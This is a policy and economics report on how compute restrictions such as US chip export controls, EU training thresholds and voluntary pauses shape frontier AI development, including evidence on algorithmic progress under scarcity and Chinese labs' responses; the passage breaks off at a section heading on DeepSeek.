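# Strategic effects of compute restrictions on frontier AI development

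## What do compute restrictions limit, and what would count as a change of direction?

A compute restriction is any rule or decision that limits an AI developer's chips, rented computing power, training run size or access to other developers' models. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The European Union places legal duties on developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and in late 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, voluntarily postponed a training run. Such limits are mostly meant to slow a developer down or buy time for safety work. But a developer with money and good researchers may respond by looking for a way to build general AI (AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do) that needs less of the restricted resource.

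### What compute is and where it goes

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Engineers measure the compute used for a single model in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A company's total capacity is easier to express as the number of Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, that would do the same work. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly seventeen times its capacity two years earlier.

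A large language model (LLM) begins as a network of numerical settings, or parameters, with no useful values in them. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and the training software measures the error and nudges the parameters to reduce it. The process then repeats across trillions of tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations per parameter per token. Leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion tokens by the time of Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. With 200 billion parameters, that much text would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. In hardware terms, OpenAI's GPT-4 occupied around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100, for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's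 *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Companies pay such bills because the return is fairly predictable. Under scaling laws, a model's average prediction error, or "loss", falls steadily as compute and data grow, so a developer can roughly forecast the result before committing the money. According to Caputo, compute and data work best in certain proportions, so a developer short of chips soon gets diminishing returns from adding more data instead. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs about 3.5-fold. Those figures deserve some caution, because Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude models, and that most of those released that year had needed less than 10^26 operations, as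 reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

After pretraining, models go through reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as coding problems or proofs, and software rewards the attempts that pass. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. RL uses compute differently from pretraining because the model has to generate many attempts before it can learn from any of them. The best share of compute for RL seems to depend on the model's size. In the experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), it rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Frontier models are hundreds of times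 larger, so these percentages may not apply to them, but the best share probably still rises with size.

Running finished models, called inference, takes the rest. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between inference for its users and research and development (R&D). Epoch AI estimated that most of the company's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Labs also run models for their own staff, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts internal coding and research agents as a separate use of compute. A limit on the largest training run therefore affects only part of what a lab does with its chips, while a limit on the chips themselves affects all of it, including the experiments through which researchers find methods that need less compute.

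### Four kinds of restriction

Regulators favour compute as a target because they can monitor and control it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that distinguish it from data, algorithms and finished models: large training runs need energy-intensive facilities that outsiders can detect, governments can block access to advanced chips, and anyone with the records can count the operations.

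The best-known restrictions apply to chip sales. The US rules of October 2022 required a licence to export chips above a performance threshold to China. A year later, officials added a second threshold, for performance relative to chip size, so that buyers could not avoid the first by combining many smaller chips. Applications for China faced a presumption of denial, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Some controls have since loosened. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include that the sale must not reduce the supply available to American customers.

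A developer that cannot buy chips may still rent them. In the mid-2020s Chinese companies apparently could lawfully rent time on advanced chips in other countries, and data centres multiplied in South-East Asia to serve them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A rule that BIS released on November 16, 2026 aims to stop this. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The limit also applies to several data centres that share work, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about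 750 H100s or H200s. If one H100 does the work of three A100s, a developer with 750 H100s would need about three years to repeat GPT-4's training run. That is enough compute for experiments and small models, but hardly enough for frontier pretraining.

Limits on access to models belong on the same list because a developer with access to a strong model can get some of the benefit of the compute used to train it without paying for that compute. The developer does this through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies can respond by refusing customers in whole countries or by closing accounts that collect outputs in bulk. Governments can ban the export of a model's weights, which are its trained parameters. A US rule of January 2025 barred exports of closed models' weights to the country's adversaries, but the government never enforced it and dropped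 the weights control in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Access to stronger models still appears to matter considerably. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers trail American ones by six or seven months and would trail by 13 or 14 if they could not follow closely behind. That estimate covers more than distillation, since followers also copy published methods and proven efficiency gains.

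Limits on training itself range from paperwork to pauses. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as a systemic risk unless shown otherwise, and its developer must assess the dangers and report serious incidents. The 200-billion-parameter model worked out above would cross that threshold, but the threshold does not forbid the training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, proposes stricter limits. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, auditors would check the figures, and a cap, 15% in the main example, would limit the share devoted to making models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. Anthropic voluntarily postponed the pretraining of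 its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the delay.

### Three grades of redirection

Redirection is a move of money, compute or researchers that would not have happened without the restriction. Such moves can be sorted into three grades by how far they take a developer from its previous direction.

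At grade one, the developer continues in the same direction, building language models, but finds better methods for building them. This is algorithmic progress, which means getting the same performance from less compute or more performance from the same compute.

Grade two is a shift to another training stage or another chip supplier. For example, a Chinese lab might replace Nvidia's chips with domestic ones, or a lab might respond to a limit on pretraining by spending more on RL. There is good evidence that the second shift would be worthwhile. Kaplan compared pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5. The still later o3 reached 149 with a loss of 0.902. GPT-4.5, a much bigger pretraining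 effort, had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested pretraining loss as one basis for common limits, but such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan warned that limiting pretraining alone could push developers further towards RL.

A developer reaches grade three when it takes up an alternative route, meaning an approach to general AI that is not built on language models. Most of the current candidates appear in the Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

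- World models learn to predict how a scene or situation will change, especially in response to an action, so that a system can try out a plan before acting on it. Google's Genie 3, which turns a text description into an interactive video environment, is an early and limited example.
- Brain-inspired learning tries to reproduce how animals learn, from experience and with little data. Ineffable Intelligence, the start-up of the former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, pursues a close relative: RL from scratch, with no human examples to imitate.
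- Embodied AI gives the learner a real or simulated body, so that it gathers experience by moving and handling things. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 model learned to move objects that it had not seen before.
- Neurosymbolic systems combine a learned network with explicit symbolic reasoning, for instance over a map of concepts that the system can revise.

It is not always clear which work belongs in grade three. Unreasonable Labs, a neurosymbolic start-up, attaches its symbolic machinery to a language model, which makes its work look more like grade one. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on nothing but lists of moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it, so a language model may contain a world model of sorts. What a lab trains is better evidence than what it calls the result, because companies may choose a label to attract investors.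 The head of AMI Labs, a world-model start-up, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money.

Here too, a chip shortage and a cap on language-model pretraining need not push a developer in the same direction. World models also need a lot of resources. The head of another start-up, Odyssey, compared today's general-purpose ones to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and Transformer expects that they will need far more data to make the next leap. A chip shortage therefore makes both world models and language models more expensive to develop. The pretraining cap leaves world models untouched, which makes them relatively more attractive.

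### A test for redirection

Nobody can observe the world in which a given restriction never happened, so the case for redirection has to rest on timing and comparison. Redirection is shown only if the move came after the restriction, was larger where the restriction bit harder, and did not happen equally where there was none. The last condition can be put as simple arithmetic. Let *s* be the share of a group's research that goes to some alternative route. Then

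redirection = (change in *s* among restricted developers) − (change in *s* among unrestricted developers).

Suppose the share rises from 5% to 12% among Chinese labs under chip controls and from 5% to 10% among labs elsewhere. The controls could then account for two of the seven percentage points gained among Chinese labs, and the other five come from whatever raised the share in both groups.

The comparison matters because large shifts also happen without legal restrictions. OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which Transformer attributes to a shortage of chips and data centres and to the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. A Chinese lab that shifted towards RL in the same months may have done so for the same reasons. Grade three changes also happen without restrictions. World Labs, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence each raised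 about a billion dollars or more to pursue alternative routes, and the chip controls on China did not apply to any of them.

Both a restriction and a developer's response to it can be hard to date. BIS now holds that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, but those companies went on renting them, so for this test the restriction starts when access actually tightened. The response is hard to date because a developer that expects a ban may stockpile chips or change its plans early. A voluntary pause is also hard to interpret because the company chooses when it starts. Archimedes, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on later training stages anyway. If so, a shift from pretraining to RL that winter would be part of the ordinary cycle.

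The test can also make the opposite error and miss a real change of direction. If unrestricted labs copy a method that restricted labs found under pressure, the gap between the two groups closes and the figures no longer show the change. This is a serious concern for grade one, where methods spread within months, but a smaller one for grade three, where a change of route requires new staff, new data and years of work.

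Do limits on compute or on language models make a well-resourced developer change direction, and if so, how far? When a rival's path to general AI looks flawed, is it wiser to obstruct the rival, which might push it onto a better path, or to let it continue?

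## Does scarce compute speed up or slow down the search for better methods?

A developer that stays with language models can still respond to a restriction by getting more out of each chip. Economists have long disagreed about whether scarcity speeds up such improvements. In 1932 the British economist John Hicks argued that a change in the relative prices of inputs "is itself a spur to invention", and that the new inventions would use less of whatever had become expensive. By that reasoning, chip controls should push a developer towards methods that need fewer chips. But AI researchers also need chips to find and test new methods, so a shortage can make those methods more valuable while also preventing researchers from developing them.

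### When scarcity encourages invention

Economic historians have used Hicks's idea to explain why technology advanced faster in some countries than in others. H. J. Habakkuk claimed in 1962 that American industry advanced faster than British industry in the nineteenth century because American workers were scarce and expensive. Robert Allen made a similar case for eighteenth-century Britain, where wages were high and the spinning jenny spread quickly, while manufacturers in France and India, who paid less for labour, adopted it slowly. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) recounts these cases and shows that scarcity can also have the opposite effect. Expensive labour makes labour-saving machines more attractive, but it also lowers firms' profits and leaves fewer workers to use any new machine, both of which discourage investment in technology.

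Whether scarce labour encourages technical advance depends on how better technology affects the marginal product of labour, which is the output that one more worker adds. Scarcity encourages advance if better technology lowers the marginal product, as can happen when machines take over workers' tasks, and discourages advance if better technology raises it. Most standard models of economic growth assume that technology raises it, and Acemoglu thinks the long historical rise in wages makes that assumption more plausible. The direction of technical change is easier to predict than its pace, because in both cases scarce labour shifts technology so that an extra worker is worth less than he or she would otherwise have been.

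Acemoglu also gives a reason to doubt that a restricted firm will end up better off. In a competitive market where each firm already chooses the best technology for itself, making an input slightly scarcer cannot lead firms to a choice that raises their net output, because they would already have made it. Scarcity can bring a real advance only if something else is present, such as inventions that benefit other firms or a supplier that sells improved machines to everyone. Inventions that benefit other firms are common in AI, since labs copy each other's published methods. A lab under chip controls might therefore produce methods that help the whole field, but it is unlikely to be better off than it would have been with the chips, unless it had been overlooking good ideas.

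The marginal product of compute is the performance a model gains from a little more compute. On a hypothetical benchmark, a model's score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in training compute. One developer can use 10^23 operations and scores 50, while another can use 10^25 and scores 70. Method A triples effective compute at any scale. Method B works well only in large models, so it halves the small developer's effective compute but multiplies the large developer's by ten.

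| | Score with 10^23 operations | Score with 10^25 operations | Value of the extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Method A | 54.8 | 74.8 | 20 |
| Method B | 47 | 80 | 33 |

Method B raises the value of the extra compute from 20 points to 33, so it complements compute, and a developer confined to 10^23 operations has no reason to look for it. Method A gives both developers 4.8 points and leaves the value of the extra compute at 20, so scarcity doesn't change the incentive to search for it. But a company that needs a score of 60, and gains little from anything higher, can use Method A to get there with a third of the compute and then has little use for more chips. Hicks's argument therefore fits a company with a product to serve cheaply better than it fits a developer racing to build the most capable model possible.

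The chip shortage behind GPT-5's smaller pretraining run may have had this kind of effect. OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and a pretraining run of 10^27 operations would probably have occupied about half of them for three months, according to estimates in Transformer. Ways to improve models with less compute emerged at about the same time, which fits Hicks's account but does not show that the shortage prompted their discovery.

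### Methods that pay only at large scale

Real methods resemble both A and B. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call a method compute-independent if it brings similar benefits at small and large scale. They call it compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at small scale but helps as compute grows. They measure the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute the new one needs. If the old method takes 100 units and the new one takes 20, the gain is 5.

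Sanderson and colleagues first estimated gains from published results. They then trained small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They added one method at a time to see how soon the model matched the unmodified version.

| Method | Type | Gain estimated from published work | Measured gain, 50M parameters | Measured gain, 110M parameters |
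|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1, but 2–4 times faster | 1.06 | 1.00 |
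| Last three combined | Independent | none given | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The transformer is the network design behind today's language models. It uses a calculation called attention to work out how much each token in a passage bears on the others, and it can do this for all the tokens at once. Sparse attention reduces the work by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention shares part of the calculation to save memory when the finished model runs. A mixture of experts divides the network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. The compute-independent methods are more modest. Rotary embeddings encode word order, layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and FlashAttention rearranges the attention calculation to suit the chip's memory without changing the result.

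The published results suggest that the biggest gains come from compute-dependent methods, but the experiments only weakly support the distinction between these and compute-independent methods. Neither of the compute-dependent methods tested beat the baseline, so the tests show that these methods do less harm at larger scale, but not that they eventually help. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is unexpected for methods that should help equally at every scale. Some figures are also puzzling. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower error than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), which by the paper's formula should mean a gain of at least 1.

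Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits can slow progress but cannot stop it, because a developer whose compute stopped growing could still find compute-independent methods. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a near-frontier Chinese model built under chip controls. They add that a lab with plenty of compute may find more of these methods, since it can test many more ideas. Scarcity may make a lab more eager to find methods that need less compute without making it better at finding them.

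Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give more weight to scale. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To see where the gain came from, they removed modern components from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Adding all the tested improvements to an older type of network made it 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7 times. Even with generous allowances for untested methods, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

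They found much of the rest by comparing transformers with LSTMs, older networks that read text one token after another. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the compute of a notable model in 2023, gives an advantage of 352 times. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and all the compute-independent methods together contribute only 2.6. The product of these three factors is roughly 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the two compute-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

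That figure relies on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of the trend becomes a large one by 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. How to classify individual methods is less settled. Gundlach and colleagues treat a mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, whereas Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of sevenfold or more and classify it as compute-dependent.

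If most gains depend on scale, limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress. Developers would get less from methods they already know, and they might overlook a good new method because it looks unimpressive in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues mention regulation as one possible cause of such a slowdown, along with energy and chip supply.

The loss from known methods is easy to overstate, though, because the size of a gain depends on the baseline. Suppose two developers both train transformers and one has ten times as much compute. The gap is tenfold when measured in transformer compute. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, it is more than twentyfold when measured in the compute that a design from 2012 would need to match each model, although the models themselves have not changed. A restricted developer that already uses transformers is therefore behind only by its shortage of chips.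 Its main difficulty is the next compute-dependent invention, which would be worth less to it than to its rival.

### How much compute discovery takes

The transformer needed large-scale training to show its full value, but its inventors developed it with little compute, using about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. These figures come from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which catalogues 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions of the two models. For each method, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware. Nine of the methods took almost no operations. Many of these rearranged a calculation without changing its result, so researchers could check them without training a whole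 model. Some still needed a lot of hardware, such as ZeRO, a technique for spreading training over many chips, which took the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

Barnett then counted how many of the methods researchers could have developed under various compute caps. About half would still have been possible with a limit on total operations equal to GPT-2's training run, or with a limit of eight H100s. Even these figures probably exaggerate the effect of a cap, since researchers could run their chips for longer or design experiments that need less compute. Methods vary so widely in the compute they require that doubling what researchers could do under a cap would allow only a few more, and a cap would have to be very tight to exclude most of them. Barnett therefore expects caps alone to do little to slow algorithmic progress, and thinks US chip controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states,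 which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

Half of the methods may not account for half of the progress, because the count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. In this case, weighting methods by their contribution strengthens Barnett's argument. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the transformer alone accounts for 72% of the gains, and its inventors used a machine with about 1% of the capacity of eight H100s. The transformer also showed a large gain in translation tests almost immediately, so small experiments were enough to make it look promising.

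Small experiments can mislead researchers, as the history of Chinchilla scaling shows. An influential rule from 2020 told developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger models and relatively little into more data. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models used to derive the rule. The old rule and the Chinchilla rule that replaced it give similar results over the range first tested but diverge at larger scales. A developer that could run only small experiments might have followed the wrong rule for years, or until someone with more chips published the right one.

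Barnett's method also leaves out some of the compute used in research. It counts only the experiments in the first published paper, so it misses failed attempts and most later checks that a method holds up in large models. It also omits closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which may use far more compute for research. The compute needed to discover new methods is also rising. Among methods that needed a significant amount of compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware capacity across the catalogue grew about 2.1-fold a year, while computing speed per dollar improved only 1.3-fold. If the trend continued to 2028, the median method would take around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations. The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips begins to apply at fewer chips, about 750 H100s, although Chinese developers also have chips of their own.

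All these figures come from a period when leading labs had plenty of compute. Barnett acknowledges that researchers facing a shortage would probably run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and choose problems that need less compute.

They might also hire more people. Whether that would make up for missing chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a firm can replace one with the other fairly easily. Below 1, they are complements. At zero, the firm needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs a driver for each car. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine compute *K* and labour *L* into a single measure of research effort:

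*F* = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and a restriction removes three quarters of a developer's compute. If σ is 2.58, the developer could maintain its research effort by employing about 2.1 times as many researchers. If σ is 1, it would need four times as many, and if σ is near zero, no number would be enough.

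Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they measured research compute as the number of operations, σ was 2.58, which would make chips and researchers good substitutes. It fell to −0.10 when they instead counted the experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and experiments almost perfect complements.

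The results differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. For example, if an operation becomes half as expensive while the largest training runs grow fivefold, an experiment on the scale of the largest run costs two and a half times as much. If operations are the right unit, labs bought far more of something that was getting cheaper, as one would expect if they could easily use it in place of staff. If large experiments are the right unit, labs devoted a growing share of their spending to something that was becoming more expensive relative to staff, which suggests that staff could not replace it.

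Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio is also doubtful. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, which would make research compute nine times training compute. They call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and suggest that labs give teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure the results. It would be easier to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers or twice the compute.

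Labour and compute are becoming harder to separate. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI agents do much of the research, chips provide part of the labour as well as running the experiments, so a chip shortage reduces both. A restricted developer could still hire people, but its rivals' advantage in automated researchers would grow with their advantage in chips.

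There is little public evidence on when experiments become the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI labour replaces human labour in research, leaves shortages of experimental compute to future work. The evaluation organisation METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic in 2026, estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding also concerns a company that can legally buy the best chips, so it is weak evidence about companies that cannot.

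### The pace of algorithmic progress up to 2026

Estimates of how quickly methods improve vary considerably. Cunningham and colleagues collect several, each expressed as the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate a factor of 3 for pretraining. For all stages of training together, one 2025 estimate is 3.5 and Ho's 2026 estimate is 10. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 1.5 at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. As a simple check, the compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year.

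A compute restriction sets a developer back less when algorithmic progress is fast, but only if the developer can find or copy the new methods and use them well with fewer chips. Suppose unrestricted labs increase their training compute fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, while better methods make each operation three times as productive each year. Their effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. A developer with the same methods but a fixed stock of chips would need about two and a half years to match one year of that growth. If methods improved tenfold a year instead, the unrestricted labs' effective compute would grow 50-fold a year, and the restricted developer would need about 1.7 years to match it.

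The most recent figures suggest that methods now matter a great deal. Some of the Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations in 2026 advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some used far fewer. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations in 2025 if OpenAI had followed the earlier trend of its GPT series. According to IT之家, McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up further as AI takes on more algorithmic research, even if training runs do not get much bigger.

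Like OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet improved with almost no change in pretraining loss. The three Claude models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to figures from Kaplan that IT之家 published. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues of how capability relates to compute, under which a ten-point rise would normally take about 4.7 times as much training compute. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic's index may not use quite the same scale, and part of the improvement may have come from using more compute for RL.

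As OpenAI's pretraining improved, the loss on its main test set fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models, according to the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The decline became much steeper in 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, so its experience does not show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more chips. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also remarked that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. If so, even researchers with few chips may be able to find some useful methods.

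Anthropic's low training figures are strong evidence that a cap on the size of a single run would not keep a developer from the frontier. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of a chip shortage. If Anthropic divides its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, a model trained with 10^26 operations could depend on experiments that used nearly ten times as many, and a developer without those chips might never have found the training method. McCandlish, too, still regards compute as an important foundation of AI research. On balance, a restricted developer can probably keep improving its methods, particularly by copying, but there is little evidence that scarcity speeds up progress in the field as a whole.

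### Routes that these measurements leave out

All of this evidence concerns better ways to build language models. None of it measures whether scarce compute helps or hinders the discovery of a different route to general AI. A compute-equivalent gain compares two methods by the compute they need to reach the same score. Sanderson and Gundlach and their colleagues use the error in predicting text as that score, which can't be applied to a world model that predicts video or an agent that learns from scratch by trial and error. Barnett's catalogue includes only methods that ended up in two families of language models, and Whitfill and Wu counted staff and chips without looking at what the staff were working on.

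The replacement of LSTMs by transformers comes closest to such a discovery in their data, although both designs learn by predicting text. It suggests that a major new design can begin on very modest hardware. But it is a single success chosen in hindsight, and nobody has counted the designs that did well in small tests and failed in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that some methods perform worse than existing ones at small scale and would overtake them only with much more compute. A developer short of chips could start work on such a method and still be unable to find out whether it works.

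## How did Chinese AI companies respond to the chip controls?

Chinese AI companies have worked under American chip controls since 2022, and they have the money and researchers to change their approach. They might respond as China did in an earlier dispute over supercomputers. In April 2015 the US government refused Intel a licence to sell China processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking with processors designed in China. It ran the ranking's standard test almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2.

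Sunway owed little to the ban, because Chinese engineers had been developing its processor family for about a decade and had already built a smaller supercomputer with it. The ban had a more direct effect on Tianhe-2, where engineers replaced Intel's accelerator chips with a Chinese design and had almost doubled the machine's speed by 2018. In both cases China switched suppliers and kept building the same kind of machine. This is harder to do for AI, because TaihuLight needed a one-time supply of about 41,000 processors, while a leading AI company needs hundreds of thousands and has to keep buying newer ones.

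### Four years of controls

The rules of October 7, 2022 covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). They restricted a chip only if it calculated fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia therefore designed the H800 for Chinese customers, which calculated about as fast as an H100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. China obtained about 790,000 H800s and similar A800s before the rules of October 2023 stopped the sales, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Nvidia's next substitute, the H20, was much slower at calculation. China had still imported the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s in H20s by the time the United States began to require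 a licence for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

In December 2024 BIS restricted supplies that China would need to make its own AI chips. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the new controls, which cover chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. A month later the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

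From mid-2025, China also restricted imports of American chips. The United States allowed H20 sales again in July, but China effectively blocked them from about August. When the United States moved to allow sales of the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, Chinese companies ordered more than two million. In January 2026, Chinese officials told customs agents not to admit the H200 and told companies not to buy it unless necessary, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. The officials gave no reason, but they may have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers or gain leverage in talks with the United States.

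Beijing admitted the first limited H200 deliveries in August, but companies had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 remained in Hong Kong. Nvidia then stopped shipping them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

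The rule on overseas data centres took effect on November 19, 2026. Besides limiting renting, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster. It also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule still does not cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts that officials will clarify this.

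### What DeepSeek changed

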